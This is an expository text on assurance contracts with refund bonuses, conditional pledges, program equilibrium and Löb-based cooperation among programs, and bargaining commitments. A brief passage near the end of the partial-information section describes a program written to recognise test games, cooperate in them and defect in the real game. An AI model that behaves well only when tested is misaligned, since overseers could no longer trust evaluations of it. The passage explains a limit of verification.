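With eight pledges required, the bonus eliminates every equilibrium in which the bridge doesn't get built, because someone who has stayed out could gain at least 1 by joining. But it doesn't prevent free riding. The 45 equilibria with eight pledgers and two free riders remain, and the neighbours still have to settle on one. If they cannot, and all pledge with the same probability, the bonus raises that probability to about 0.69 and the chance of success from 22 to 37 per cent.

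Tabarrok expected a profit-seeking entrepreneur to fund the bonus. An organiser who requires all ten pledges earns 20 if the contract succeeds and pays at most nine bonuses of 1 if it fails. In equilibrium it always succeeds, so she never pays. Tabarrok compares this to a promise to repay bank depositors in full, which can prevent the run that would make the promise expensive. The bonus can be very small, provided that it exceeds any cost of pledging. But the promise to pay it must be enforceable, because once the contract has failed, the organiser would rather keep her money.

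She could also charge more, since pledging remains the dominant strategy at any price below 15. A monopolist could charge just under 15 and take almost all of the bridge's net value of 70. Tabarrok thought competition between organisers would push the price down to 8, a tenth of the cost.

The finances are worse when only eight pledges are required at 10 each. Eight payments just cover the cost, so the organiser earns something only if a ninth or tenth person pledges. In the equilibrium where everyone pledges with probability 0.69, she pays out 3.8 in bonuses on average and collects only 1.7 in surplus pledges. She would need a higher price or a sponsor. *Donation-Based Crowdfunding with Refund Bonuses* (Cason and Zubrickas, 2019) suggests that a crowdfunding platform could fund bonuses by charging successful campaigns a higher fee, or that an outside donor could fund them.

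Exclusion is another way to deal with free riders. If the organiser can put a locked gate on the bridge and give keys only to people who pledged, anyone who doesn't pledge gets nothing, regardless of what the others do. If the contract also offers a bonus, pledging is then the dominant strategy at any threshold.

A developer who needs several neighbouring plots faces a related problem, because each owner can hold out for a higher price. Marginal Revolution's *Breaking Ground* (2026) reports an experiment with refund bonuses for owners who agree to sell. The section on laboratory experiments covers tests of refunds and bonuses.

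### Contributions of any size

The organiser has so far asked everyone for the same amount. Bagnoli and Lipman (1989), in *Provision of Public Goods*, let people offer any amount, with a refund if the total falls short. If everyone knows what the bridge is worth to each neighbour, any contributions that add up to exactly 80 are an equilibrium, as long as nobody gives more than 15. Anyone who gave less would stop the bridge from being built, and any extra would be wasted.

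In other equilibria, too little money comes in. Bagnoli and Lipman rule these out by assuming that people never use dominated strategies, even by mistake. In one of their examples, a streetlight costs 1 and is worth 0.6 to each of two people. Neither will offer 0.6 or more, because a lower offer could leave them better off and never leaves them worse off. Each therefore knows that an offer of 0.4 or less cannot succeed, so both offer more than 0.4. If one offers 0.45, the other does best to offer the remaining 0.55, and the streetlight gets built.

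They prove that this works for any number of people when there is one project to fund. The remaining outcomes are exactly the core, the outcomes that no group could improve on by acting alone. But outcomes in the core can be very unequal. In the footbridge example, one has five neighbours paying 15 each, a sixth paying 5 and the other four paying nothing.

The result also depends on everyone knowing the cost. *Private provision of a discrete public good with uncertain cost* (Nitzan and Romano, 1990) showed that when the cost is uncertain, people often give too little in every equilibrium. Suppose the bridge will turn out to cost either 80 or 100, with equal probability, after everyone has pledged, and that the organiser keeps any surplus. The bridge's total value is 150, so it is worth building at either cost. But if the pledges total 100, anyone giving more than 7.5 would do better to give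 nothing, because the other pledges would still cover the lower cost and he would get 15 half the time without paying. The ten neighbours cannot reach 100 by giving at most 7.5 each, so they never fund the bridge at the higher cost.

Zubrickas (2014), in *The provision point mechanism with refund bonuses*, adapted the bonus to contributions of any size by making it proportional to each contribution. Suppose the organiser sets aside a pool *B* and, if the total is below 80, divides it among contributors in proportion to what they offered. It is then no longer an equilibrium for everyone to give nothing, because a single small contributor would receive the whole pool.

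However, a contributor can now cause the project to fail and still collect a bonus. If the total is exactly 80 and he has offered *x*, he gets 15 − *x*. By offering a tiny amount less, he gets a refund and a bonus of about *xB*/80. He will keep to his offer only if

15 − *x* ≥ *xB*/80, or *x* ≤ 15 × 80/(80 + *B*)

*Referral-Embedded Provision Point Mechanisms for Crowdfunding of Public Projects* (2016) states the general version of this condition. If *B* is 10, nobody will give more than 13.3, which rules out some of the most unequal divisions. If *B* is 70, nobody will give more than 8, so all ten must give exactly 8. If *B* is more than 70, the most that people will give adds up to less than 80, and there is no pure-strategy equilibrium. If the neighbours valued the bridge differently, a pool equal to its net value would make each pay the same fraction of what the bridge is worth to him.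 *Enhancing fundraising with refund bonuses* (Cason and Zubrickas, 2017) describes the same limit: the good always gets funded in equilibrium as long as the bonus pool does not exceed its net value.

This limit does not apply to Tabarrok's fixed pledges. With ten pledges required, pledging is dominant even if the bonus is 20, because a neighbour who hopes the contract will fail can make it fail only by staying out, and he then gets no bonus.

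Choosing the bonus is harder when people do not know the total value of the project. Cason and Zubrickas explain that large bonuses can then cause worthwhile projects to fail. Suppose the organiser offers 10 per cent of each contribution as a bonus, and the neighbours' values turn out to total only 84. The bridge is still worth building, with a net value of 4. But the group would earn nearly 8 in bonuses if contributions fell just short of 80, so they would prefer the project to fail.

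### Private values and large groups

Private values are not a problem if everyone is certain to value the project at more than the price. Suppose each neighbour's value is somewhere from 12 to 18 and known only to him. If the price is 10, all ten pledges are required and there is a bonus, pledging is a dominant strategy for each neighbour.

Requiring everyone to pledge becomes risky if some people may not want the project. If each neighbour has a one in ten chance of valuing the bridge at nothing, the chance that all ten want it is only 35 per cent. Among a hundred people, the chance is about 1 in 38,000. Someone who doesn't want the bridge could then pledge just to collect the bonus, almost certain that the contract would fail.

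The organiser can lower the threshold, but each person then has less reason to think that his pledge matters. Tabarrok analysed this case by assuming that people know only their own value and the probabilities of other people's. Each accepts the contract if he values the good at *V\** or more. Someone who values it at exactly *V\** is indifferent between accepting and refusing, so what he expects to pay, less any bonus he expects to receive, must equal *V\** times his chance of being pivotal. Everyone who accepts expects to pay the same amount. Adding these payments over everyone likely to accept gives the organiser's expected revenue, net of bonuses:

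*V\** × *K* × (probability that exactly *K* people accept)

*K* is the number of pledges required. If exactly *K* people accept, each of them is pivotal, so none of them could have had the good without paying. The organiser's profit comes entirely from this possibility.

Tabarrok worked out the best contract when values are equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1 and the good costs nothing to produce. *V\** is about one half, the threshold is about half the population, and the contract succeeds half the time. Expected profit grows only with the square root of the number of people, because the probability that exactly half of them accept falls roughly in proportion to one over that square root. Tabarrok stated instead that profit is proportional to the number of people. The formula gives an expected profit of 2 from a good worth 50 in total with a hundred people, and 20 from a good worth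 5,000 with 10,000 people.

This is a serious limitation for large projects. The blog post *scaling laws for dominant assurance contracts* concludes that such contracts cannot raise much money under most realistic conditions, because it is hard to identify many people who all value a good above some minimum. It also suggests that better predictions of people's preferences might help. Small uncertainties are less damaging, at least in small groups. Bagnoli and Lipman note that each of their efficient equilibria for a single project is close to an equilibrium of a game in which people are slightly unsure of each other's values.

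### Pledges that depend on how much others give

Many public goods, unlike a footbridge, can be provided in larger or smaller amounts. A single round of contributions can then fail even when everyone knows how much everyone values the good. In another of Bagnoli and Lipman's examples, one streetlight is worth 1 to each of two people, and a second is worth a further 0.7 to each. One streetlight costs 1 and two cost 2.3, so it is efficient to build both. But if the two people raise 2.3, at least one of them has given more than 1. That person could give 1 less and lose only the second streetlight, which is worth 0.7 to them.

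Bagnoli and Lipman's solution is to raise money for one streetlight at a time and stop when a round falls short. They also mention letting each person submit a schedule of how much they would pledge for each number of streetlights. They conjecture that this would work too, but think it gives the person collecting the money a great deal of responsibility.

Schedules can also depend directly on what other people give. Suppose ten people live beside a polluted river, and each payment of 10 towards cleaning it gives each of them a benefit of 2. Someone who pays alone loses 8, but if all ten pay, each gains 10. Each person names a number and promises to pay if at least that many people, including himself, pay. The organiser then finds the largest group whose members' conditions are all met.

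Suppose seven people name six, two name ten, and one refuses to pay. The organiser starts with the nine willing to pay under some condition. Nine payers are too few for the two who named ten, so she drops them. Seven remain, which is enough for those who named six, so they pay and gain 4 each. The other three pay nothing and gain 14 each.

The numbers people name determine how much free riding is possible. If everyone names eight, one person can withdraw and get 18 instead of 10, because the other nine still pay. If everyone names ten, a person who withdraws stops all the payments and loses his gain of 10. Unlike in an ordinary assurance contract, the participants set the thresholds themselves.

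Andreas Reischmann and Jörg Oechssler proposed a mechanism of this kind, the conditional contribution mechanism, for people who can revise their conditions over repeated rounds. Revision allows a group in which nobody is paying to start. Someone who offers to pay if all ten do takes no risk, because he will either pay nothing or gain 10. Once all ten have made that offer, they all pay. A group can also settle on fewer payers. If six people offer to pay if six do, and the other four refuse, the six gain 2 each and the four gain 12 each. A refuser who offered to join the six would get only 4, and a payer who withdrew would get nothing, so none of them has a reason to change.

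The mathematician Jobst Heitzig has studied conditional commitments in which people can vary how much they give as well as whether they give. Someone might offer 5 if the others give 40 between them, and 10 if they give 90. The organiser can find the outcome by starting with everyone's largest offer and repeatedly reducing any offer whose condition fails, until every condition holds. If nobody's offer falls when others give more, this produces the largest contributions that satisfy everyone's conditions. Such commitments cannot contradict each other the way the two retailers' price promises did.

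People who choose their own conditions still need some idea of what others will do. If one of the ten residents will never pay, the other nine gain nothing if they insist on ten payers, but could gain 8 each if they insist on nine.

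## Theorems about programs that read each other

Conditional pledges need an organiser who collects them and works out who pays. Two computer programs can coordinate without an organiser if each can read and respond to the other's code.

In a program game, each player submits a program that takes the other players' programs as input and outputs an action. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, each of the two programs outputs "cooperate" or "defect", and the players get the usual payoffs for those actions. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of the program game, meaning that no player could gain by alone submitting a different program. Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the term in *Program Equilibrium* (2004).

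Players can still submit programs that ignore their input. If both submit a program that always defects, neither gains by submitting a different one, so mutual defection is still an equilibrium. The theorems below concern the cooperative equilibria that also exist.

### Programs that cooperate only with copies

The simplest cooperative program cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Preston McAfee described such a program in 1984, J. V. Howard in 1988 and Tennenholtz in 2004. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) calls it CliqueBot.

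If both players submit CliqueBot, both programs cooperate and each player gets 2. If Row submits anything else, Column's program defects, and Row gets 1 if her program defects and 0 if it cooperates. She therefore has no reason to change, and neither does Column. Hofstadter's argument for cooperation required two players to know that they reason identically, whereas CliqueBot only checks whether the other program's text matches its own.

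CliqueBot needs its own text to make the comparison, but no program can contain a complete quotation of itself. Programmers solve this with a technique called quining, in which the program stores a template of itself with a gap and rebuilds its full text by inserting a copy of the template into the gap.

Tennenholtz used the same idea to prove a folk theorem, which shows that pairs of identical programs can reach roughly the same range of payoffs as the devices in the commitment folk theorem.

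*Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that even changing a comment in the code is enough to break these equilibria. If Row's copy of CliqueBot has one extra space, each program finds a mismatch and defects, and both players get 1. Two people who write their programs separately will almost never produce the same text, so they must agree on the text first. A program could instead hold a list of acceptable partners, but its author would have to decide in advance which programs belong on the list and check that each would cooperate in return.

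### The regress between conditional cooperators

A better program would respond to what the other program does, whatever its wording. The obvious rule is to cooperate if the other program cooperates. But if both players submit programs that apply this rule by running each other, Row's program runs Column's, which runs Row's, and so on, so neither ever produces an output. Peter Danielson encountered this regress when he wrote Gauthier's constrained maximizers as computer programs for *Artificial Morality* (1992).

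The rule also doesn't determine what the programs do. If each does what the other does, they could both cooperate or both defect.

In *Definable and Contractible Contracts* (2012), Michael Peters and Balázs Szentes dealt with the same circularity in contracts whose terms depend on other contracts. They gave every contract a code number and let each contract's terms depend on the other contracts' numbers, so the terms can be applied without first working out what the other contracts require. CliqueBot avoids the regress in a similar way, by reading only the other program's text. Programs that respond to behaviour need a different method, and researchers have found two, one based on proof and one based on simulation.

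### FairBot and Löb's theorem

Barasz and colleagues study FairBot, a program that cooperates if it can prove that the other program cooperates with it, and otherwise defects. FairBot looks for proofs in Peano Arithmetic, a standard set of axioms about the whole numbers. Any program's text can be encoded as a number, so "Column's program cooperates with Row's" can be written as a statement about numbers.

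If its proof system proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it. Barasz and colleagues call a program with this property unexploitable. The outcome is less obvious when two FairBots meet, since each cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other does. In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) asked about a hundred computer science students and academics what would happen, using a version of FairBot that stops searching after a fixed limit. Around 95 per cent predicted that the search would run out and the program would defect.

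In fact, both programs cooperate. The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Write □*φ* for the statement that *φ* has a proof in the system. Löb's theorem is:

If the system proves □*φ* → *φ*, then it proves *φ*.

In words, if the system can prove that a statement would be true if it had a proof, then it can prove the statement itself. This is surprising because □*φ* → *φ* seems to assert only that proofs are reliable, yet a consistent system can't prove it for every statement. If *φ* is "0 = 1", then □*φ* → *φ* means that 0 = 1 has no proof, which is to say that the system is consistent. By Löb's theorem, a system that proved this would also prove 0 = 1. Levine (2026) notes in *Math for AI Safety* that this special case is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, the theorem that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency.

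Let *A* be the statement that Row's FairBot cooperates with Column's, and *B* the statement that Column's FairBot cooperates with Row's. Mutual cooperation follows in five steps, each of which can be carried out within the system.

1. From the code, □*B* → *A* and □*A* → *B*. Each program cooperates if there is a proof that the other does.
2. Putting these together, (□*A* and □*B*) → (*A* and *B*).
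3. A proof of "*A* and *B*" supplies a proof of each part, so □(*A* and *B*) → (□*A* and □*B*).
4. From steps 2 and 3, □(*A* and *B*) → (*A* and *B*).
5. By Löb's theorem, the system proves *A* and *B*.

A proof that both programs cooperate therefore exists. Each FairBot finds one and cooperates. Barasz and colleagues credit the result to Vladimir Slepnev.

The proof of Löb's theorem avoids the regress by replacing an endless series of programs reasoning about each other with one sentence that refers to itself. Logicians can construct a sentence, *Ψ*, that is equivalent to "if this sentence has a proof, then *C*", where *C* is the statement that both programs cooperate. If *Ψ* has a proof, the system can check that proof, so it can also prove that *Ψ* has a proof. Combining the two proofs gives a proof of *C*, and by step 4 a proof of *C* makes *C* true. So if *Ψ* has a proof, then *C*. This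 conclusion is equivalent to *Ψ*, so the reasoning is itself a proof of *Ψ*, and *C* follows.

Mutual defection would also be consistent with each program doing what the other does. But FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof that the other program will cooperate, and defects only if it finds none, so a proof that both programs cooperate leads them to do so.

*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) separates the claim that this is an equilibrium into two parts: the two programs cooperate, which Löb's theorem establishes, and neither player gains by switching. If Row switches to a program that defects against FairBot, Column's FairBot cannot prove that Row's program cooperates, so FairBot defects and Row gets 1. If she switches to one that cooperates, she gets at most 2, the payoff she already had.

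None of the five steps requires the two programs to have the same source code. Two FairBots cooperate even if they are written in different programming languages. They can also use different formal systems, provided that both systems can prove every theorem of some shared system strong enough for the argument.

### PrudentBot

FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates, and so gets 2 when it could have had 3. Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot to get 3 in this case. PrudentBot cooperates only if it can prove that the other program cooperates with it and defects against DefectBot, which always defects. CooperateBot cooperates with DefectBot, so PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot. The table gives the row program's payoff against each opponent.

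| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DefectBot | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| CliqueBot | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| FairBot | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| PrudentBot | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

PrudentBot runs its second test in a stronger formal system, Peano Arithmetic plus an axiom stating that Peano Arithmetic is consistent. Without the extra axiom, it would defect against its own copies. To cooperate with a copy, it must prove that the copy defects against DefectBot, which the copy does because it finds no proof in Peano Arithmetic that DefectBot cooperates. An inconsistent system would prove everything, so showing that no such proof exists requires assuming that Peano Arithmetic is consistent, which Peano Arithmetic cannot prove about itself.

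The test against a third program is also unavoidable for programs of this type, which choose their actions only by what they can prove about the other program's behaviour. Once a program and FairBot provably cooperate, FairBot's cooperation is as certain as CooperateBot's. A program that checks only how others act towards it cannot tell the two apart, so it must either cooperate with both or lose FairBot's cooperation.

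Barasz and colleagues argue that readers who think it a virtue to cooperate with an unconditional cooperator are imagining the program as a person. In their example, someone with a cold is deciding whether to go out and infect her friends. The virus has "cooperated" with her on paper, because it could have mutated and put her in hospital but did not, yet nobody thinks she owes it anything in return. If she cared about the virus as much as about her friends, her payoffs would change and she would no longer be in a prisoner's dilemma. Critch and colleagues give a different reason to favour PrudentBot, which is that it could drive unconditional cooperators out of a population and so leave DefectBot with fewer programs to exploit.

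No program, including PrudentBot, can be the best against every opponent, because for any program *X*, someone could write another that cooperates with everything except *X*. Barasz and colleagues also describe TrollBot, which cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with DefectBot. PrudentBot loses TrollBot's cooperation by defecting against DefectBot, though the same caution helps it against other opponents. The researchers doubt that such programs would arise naturally, but did not find a precise definition of "best" that excludes them.

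### Proofs of limited length

FairBot as described may search forever, because it defects only if no proof exists. A program that has to finish must limit its search. Critch and colleagues define DUPOC ("defect unless proof of cooperation"), which searches proofs of at most *k* characters and defects if none shows that the other program will cooperate. CUPOD ("cooperate unless proof of defection") cooperates unless it finds a proof of at most *k* characters that the other program will defect. Later work calls these programs DupocBot and CupodBot.

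The limit *k* on proof length can change the outcome. If *k* is 10, CupodBot cooperates with DefectBot and gets 0, because ten characters are too few to prove that DefectBot defects. If *k* is a billion, it easily finds the proof and defects.

Andrew Critch proved the version of Löb's theorem that these programs need, first in the 2016 paper and then in a 2019 journal article. Let *p*(*k*) be a statement about programs with limit *k*. Suppose the system proves that, for every *k* above some number, *p*(*k*) is true if *p*(*k*) has a proof of at most *k* characters. Then *p*(*k*) is true for all sufficiently large *k*, and the system can prove this. The proof of the general statement has a fixed length, and applying it to a particular *k* adds little more than the digits of *k*, so the whole proof fits within the limit once *k* is large enough.

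If *p*(*k*) is the statement that DupocBot cooperates with its copy, a proof of *p*(*k*) in at most *k* characters makes it true, so two DupocBots with a large enough limit cooperate. The same reasoning applies to CupodBot with the actions reversed. A short proof that CupodBot defects against its copy would make it defect, so such a proof exists and two CupodBots defect against each other. This happens even though CupodBot looks more cooperative than DupocBot, in that it never defects against a program that cooperates with it.

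Critch and colleagues suggest that institutions might use the same argument. Two companies could inspect each other's rules, staff and culture, and each find that the other will cooperate once it is confident of cooperation in return. They could then sign a document predicting that both will cooperate. The document would not be a contract and would add no penalties, but everyone who read it could see that the prediction would come true. Institutions that resemble CupodBot may cooperate only because they know too little about each other to predict defection, and start to defect when they become more transparent. Critch and colleagues advise such institutions to change their policies first.

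The theorem does not carry over easily from programs to companies, because it assumes that each program reads the code the other will actually run, and a company's rules describe its conduct far less exactly. Barasz and colleagues call their set-up artificial for this reason and consider it far from straightforward to apply to governments and corporations. They claim to have shown that this kind of cooperation is possible, but do not claim that it is practical.

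It is also unclear how large *k* must be. Levine lists this as an open problem and proposes, as a first experiment, finding the smallest limit at which two specific programs cooperate under a weak proof system.

### DupocBot against CupodBot

Critch and colleagues could not determine what happens when DupocBot meets CupodBot, though they conjectured that DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates. A short symmetry argument would prove this if exchanging "cooperate" and "defect" turned each program into the other. The programs would then have to choose opposite actions, and DupocBot would have to be the one that defects, because it never cooperates with a defector. But Critch and colleagues saw that the symmetry is imperfect, because the exchange does not change the inside of the proof checker. If the system represents cooperation by 0 and defection by 1, for example, a proof about one action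 may be longer than the corresponding proof about the other.

*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti et al., 2026) solves the problem by choosing a proof system in which the exchange works. The system is Peano Arithmetic with an added symbol for each of the two actions and an axiom that one symbol stands for 0 and the other for 1, without specifying which. Swapping the two symbols throughout a proof therefore gives another valid proof of the same length.

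DupocBot searches for a proof that CupodBot cooperates with it, while CupodBot searches for a proof that DupocBot defects against it. Swapping the actions turns each statement into the other, so either both searches succeed or both fail.

| | DupocBot | CupodBot |
|---|---|---|
| Both searches succeed | Cooperates | Defects |
| Both searches fail | Defects | Cooperates |

The first row is impossible, because DupocBot would have proved that CupodBot cooperates when it defects. Both searches must therefore fail, so DupocBot defects, CupodBot cooperates, and their owners get 3 and 0. This holds for every limit *k*. DupocBot defects even though CupodBot cooperates, because the proof it would need is too long for it to find.

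The result applies to the proof system that Duclaux and colleagues built. Critch and colleagues had asked about any system that meets some general conditions, and the swap does not settle the question for systems without the symmetry.

Duclaux and colleagues checked their results with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. Language models wrote most of the 159,000 lines, but Lean accepts a proof only if every step is valid. More than half of the lines prove that the formal system can verify its own proofs without the verification becoming too long, which the bounded version of Löb's theorem requires. Critch had assumed a stronger form of this.

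Such checking is worthwhile because intuition is unreliable here. Critch and colleagues described a program that defects if it can prove that its own cooperation would imply the other program's defection, and stated that it cooperates with CooperateBot. Duclaux and colleagues show that, with a large enough limit, it defects against every program. In logic, "if I cooperate, then you defect" is true whenever I don't cooperate. A proof of the statement would therefore make the program defect, which would make the statement true. By Löb's theorem, it follows that the statement is provable, so the program defects.

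### What the machine-checked proofs leave open

Duclaux and colleagues work out the outcomes of 69 of the 78 possible pairings among twelve programs, including pairings of a program with a copy of itself. The outcomes of the other nine depend on how hard it is to prove that a search will fail.

Take a program that searches for a proof that its opponent is CupodBot, defects if it finds one, and cooperates otherwise. It cooperates with DupocBot because its search fails. DupocBot will cooperate in return only if it can prove, in at most *k* characters, that the program cooperates. This requires proving that the program's own search, also of up to *k* characters, finds nothing.

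A failed proof search is sometimes hard to certify. For example, a program might look for a proof that it defects against its own copy, cooperating if it finds one and defecting otherwise. If it found such a proof, it would cooperate, and the proof's conclusion would be false. So the search fails and the program defects. The statement that it defects is therefore true, but has no proof within the search limit.

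In the nine unresolved cases, a short enough certificate would give the system an unexpectedly short proof that it contains no short contradiction. Logicians know that any such proof must exceed a certain length, but not whether it can be as short as these programs need. In the example above, both programs cooperate if a short enough certificate exists; otherwise DupocBot defects and gets 3 while the other program gets 0.

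The same question affects PrudentBot. Critch and colleagues had asked whether a version with limited resources exists, and Duclaux and colleagues construct one that uses the same limit for both of its searches. It is unknown whether this version cooperates with its own copy. The original PrudentBot could use a stronger formal system to show that a search fails, whereas a bounded program can only raise its limit on proof length. Barasz and colleagues expected their results to carry over to bounded programs with suitable limits, and here the outcome may depend on which limits are chosen.

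### Cooperation by simulation

In 2019, Caspar Oesterheld proposed a way to end the regress without logic. His program, called the *ε*-grounded FairBot, cooperates immediately with a small probability *ε*. Otherwise, it runs the other program on the *ε*-grounded FairBot's code and copies the result.

Suppose Row and Column both submit this program. Row's program usually simulates Column's, which usually simulates Row's, and so on. Each program in the chain has probability *ε* of cooperating without simulating anything, which ends the chain, so the chain contains 1/*ε* programs on average. If *ε* is 0.1, the average is ten, and the chain exceeds fifty programs about once in 200 runs. The last program cooperates and each earlier one copies the move of the program it simulated, so both players' programs always cooperate.

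To see whether this is an equilibrium, suppose Row submits a different program, which cooperates with probability *c* when it meets Column's. Column's program cooperates with probability *ε* and otherwise simulates Row's program and copies its move, so it cooperates with probability *ε* + (1 − *ε*)*c* overall. Row's program cannot cooperate more often in the simulation than in the real game, because it receives the same input in both.

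With the running payoffs, Row starts from the 1 she would get from mutual defection. She gains 2 whenever Column's program cooperates and loses 1 whenever hers does. Her average payoff is

1 + 2[*ε* + (1 − *ε*)*c*] − *c* = 1 + 2*ε* + (1 − 2*ε*)*c*

If *ε* is less than one half, her expected payoff rises with *c*, so she does best by cooperating every time, which gets her 2. If *ε* is exactly one half, she gets 2 whatever she does. If *ε* is larger, she does best by always defecting. Two of these programs are therefore in equilibrium as long as *ε* is at most one half.

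The condition is the same as one for repeated games. Tit for tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move, can sustain cooperation with these payoffs if the chance of another round is always at least one half. In the program game, each simulation takes the place of an earlier round, and the chain continues with probability 1 − *ε*.

Unlike FairBot, this program sometimes cooperates with a defector. With *ε* at 0.1, it averages 0.9 against DefectBot, which averages 1.2. A smaller *ε* reduces the loss but lengthens the chain. The program also cooperates with CooperateBot, as FairBot does.

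Simulation can take much less computation than proof. If a program searches for a proof by trying every possible string of characters, its running time grows exponentially with the length of the proof it needs. Critch and colleagues reply that the theory doesn't require such a crude search. If two DupocBots are set to try the proof of their own cooperation first, they finish in a fraction of a second. This works well when programmers expect their programs to meet DupocBots, but an unfamiliar program may still require a long search.

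Players can cooperate without choosing the same method. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022), also by Oesterheld, shows that an *ε*-grounded FairBot and a proof-based FairBot cooperate with each other. The *ε*-grounded FairBot is certain to cooperate if the proof-based one does, so a proof that both cooperate would make both cooperate, and Löb's theorem applies as before.

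Simulation is harder with three or more players, because a program that does not stop must run at least two others, each of which may run two more. In a three-player game, the number of simulations tends to multiply unless each program stops at least half the time. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024), generalise Oesterheld's program to larger groups. They prove a folk theorem for players whose programs can all read the same stream of random numbers, which lets the programs coordinate when they stop and what they do. Without this shared stream, their programs still reach many more outcomes than the original, but no simulation-based program can reach every outcome that Tennenholtz's text-matching programs can.

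### Programs that see only part of the other's code

All of these results assume that each program receives the other's complete code. Critch and colleagues argue that ordinary game theory already assumes some transparency. For two people to be in a Nash equilibrium of a one-shot game, each must somehow know what the other will do. If they can learn that much about each other, they could often reveal a commitment instead and do better. But in the prisoner's dilemma, Row can correctly predict that Column will defect without knowing how he would respond to a different program of hers, and a conditional commitment depends on that response.

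A program may need to know little about another program to cooperate with it safely. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022), by Oesterheld and four co-authors, analyses programs that observe a single number measuring how different they are. Suppose each player submits a threshold between 0 and 1, and their program cooperates if the measured difference is at most that threshold. The measured difference is the gap between the two thresholds plus a random error, drawn uniformly from 0 to 1 separately for each program.

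If both players choose a threshold of 1, the gap is 0 and both always cooperate. If Row lowers hers to 0.7, the gap becomes 0.3. Her program then cooperates only if the error is at most 0.4, a 40 per cent chance, and Column's cooperates if it is at most 0.7, a 70 per cent chance. She gains 0.6 from cooperating less but loses 0.6 because Column's program also cooperates less, so she still averages 2. Below 0.5 she does worse, because her program never cooperates and lowering her threshold further only makes Column's cooperate less. She therefore cannot gain by changing her threshold, and mutual cooperation is an equilibrium.

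The paper also proves a folk theorem. Any outcome that gives both players more than they could guarantee themselves is an equilibrium under some measure of difference. Whoever chooses the measure therefore has great power, since an arbitrary one can support a very unequal bargain. More natural measures should favour equal treatment in symmetric games, because two programs that act differently towards each other are not similar.

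Duclaux and colleagues use a more general model, in which each program receives probabilities over the programs the other player might have submitted. These may identify the program exactly, give no information about it, or fall somewhere in between. A cautious version of DupocBot might cooperate if, according to these probabilities, there is at least a 90 per cent chance that the other program provably cooperates with it. Unlike the original, this version can be exploited, because the other program may still defect.

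A player has undetectable deviations if, whatever program she submits and whatever information it receives about the other player's program, she could replace it with one that takes any action she likes without changing the information the other program receives. Duclaux and colleagues prove that partial information is useless if both players have undetectable deviations, because the outcomes of pure program equilibria, in which nobody chooses a program at random, are then exactly the pure Nash equilibria of the original game.

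To prove this, suppose Row's and Column's programs are in equilibrium. Row could replace her program with a lookalike that plays a best response to Column's action. Column's program would receive the same information as before, so it would take the same action. Because the programs are in equilibrium, Row cannot gain from this switch, so her original program must already play a best response. The same argument applies to Column, so their actions form a Nash equilibrium of the original game. Conversely, players can reach any pure Nash equilibrium of the original game by submitting programs that ignore their input.

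In the prisoner's dilemma, only mutual defection survives. In the assurance game, mutual cooperation also survives, because neither player would want to use a lookalike that defects. Secret contracts with hired agents similarly returned the players to the game they would have played without agents.

Even extensive information about a program can fail to deter defection. Suppose Column's program receives the results of a thousand test games played by Row's program, but not its code. If Row's program can distinguish the real game from the tests, Row can write it to cooperate in every test and defect in the real game. The tests can deter her only if they include inputs that her program cannot distinguish from those of the real game.

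## The theory of commitments that conflict

In the prisoner's dilemma, the ability to commit helps both players because both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. But when there are several ways to cooperate and the players prefer different ones, each can use commitment to insist on their favourite.

Suppose Row and Column have 10 to divide and will split it equally if they negotiate freely. Before they meet, each can irrevocably commit to accepting no less than 7. If only one does so, the other's best reply is to take the remaining 3. If both do, no division satisfies both commitments and each gets nothing.

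| Dividing 10 | Column commits to 7 | Column stays flexible |
|---|---|---|
| Row commits to 7 | 0, 0 | 7, 3 |
| Row stays flexible | 3, 7 | 5, 5 |

This is a version of Chicken. Each player wants to commit if the other stays flexible (for a payoff of 7 rather than 5) and to stay flexible if the other commits (3 rather than 0). In two equilibria, one player commits and the other stays flexible, but nothing in the game determines which player does which. In the only symmetric equilibrium, each commits with probability 0.4. Both then commit 16 per cent of the time, and each gets 4.2 on average, compared with 5 if neither could commit.

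### When both sides commit

In 1982, Vincent Crawford published a formal model of the deadlock that Schelling had described between bargainers with incompatible commitments. The players announce their demands simultaneously. If the demands are incompatible, each player privately learns their own penalty for backing down, and then decides whether to do so. The bargain fails if both stand firm.

Suppose backing down costs a player nothing with probability 0.7 and more than the whole 10 with probability 0.3, so a player who demands 7 is committed to that demand three times in ten. Assume the players split the money equally if both can back down freely.

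| Row's average payoff | Column demands 7 | Column makes no demand |
|---|---|---|
| Row demands 7 | 4.55 | 5.6 |
| Row makes no demand | 4.4 | 5 |

Making commitment uncertain has turned Chicken into a prisoner's dilemma. Demanding 7 is now the dominant strategy, so both players demand it and get 4.55 each instead of 5.

If the chance of being committed were above 0.4, Row would do better to make no demand when Column demanded 7. But this incentive to back down no longer prevents conflict if the players can also choose how much to demand. Tore Ellingsen and Topi Miettinen analysed that case in 2008, with a small cost for each attempt to commit. They found that if attempts succeed with probability *q* < 1, repeatedly eliminating dominated strategies leaves only one outcome, in which both players attempt to commit and the bargain fails with probability *q*².

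To see why, suppose Column tries to commit to taking all 10. If he succeeds, Row gets nothing whether she has committed or not. If he fails, she does better if she has committed to taking all 10 herself. She should therefore try to commit, and so should he. Ignoring the small cost, each gets 5(1 − *q*²) on average, which falls as commitment devices become more reliable, from 3.75 when *q* is 0.5 to 0.95 when *q* is 0.9.

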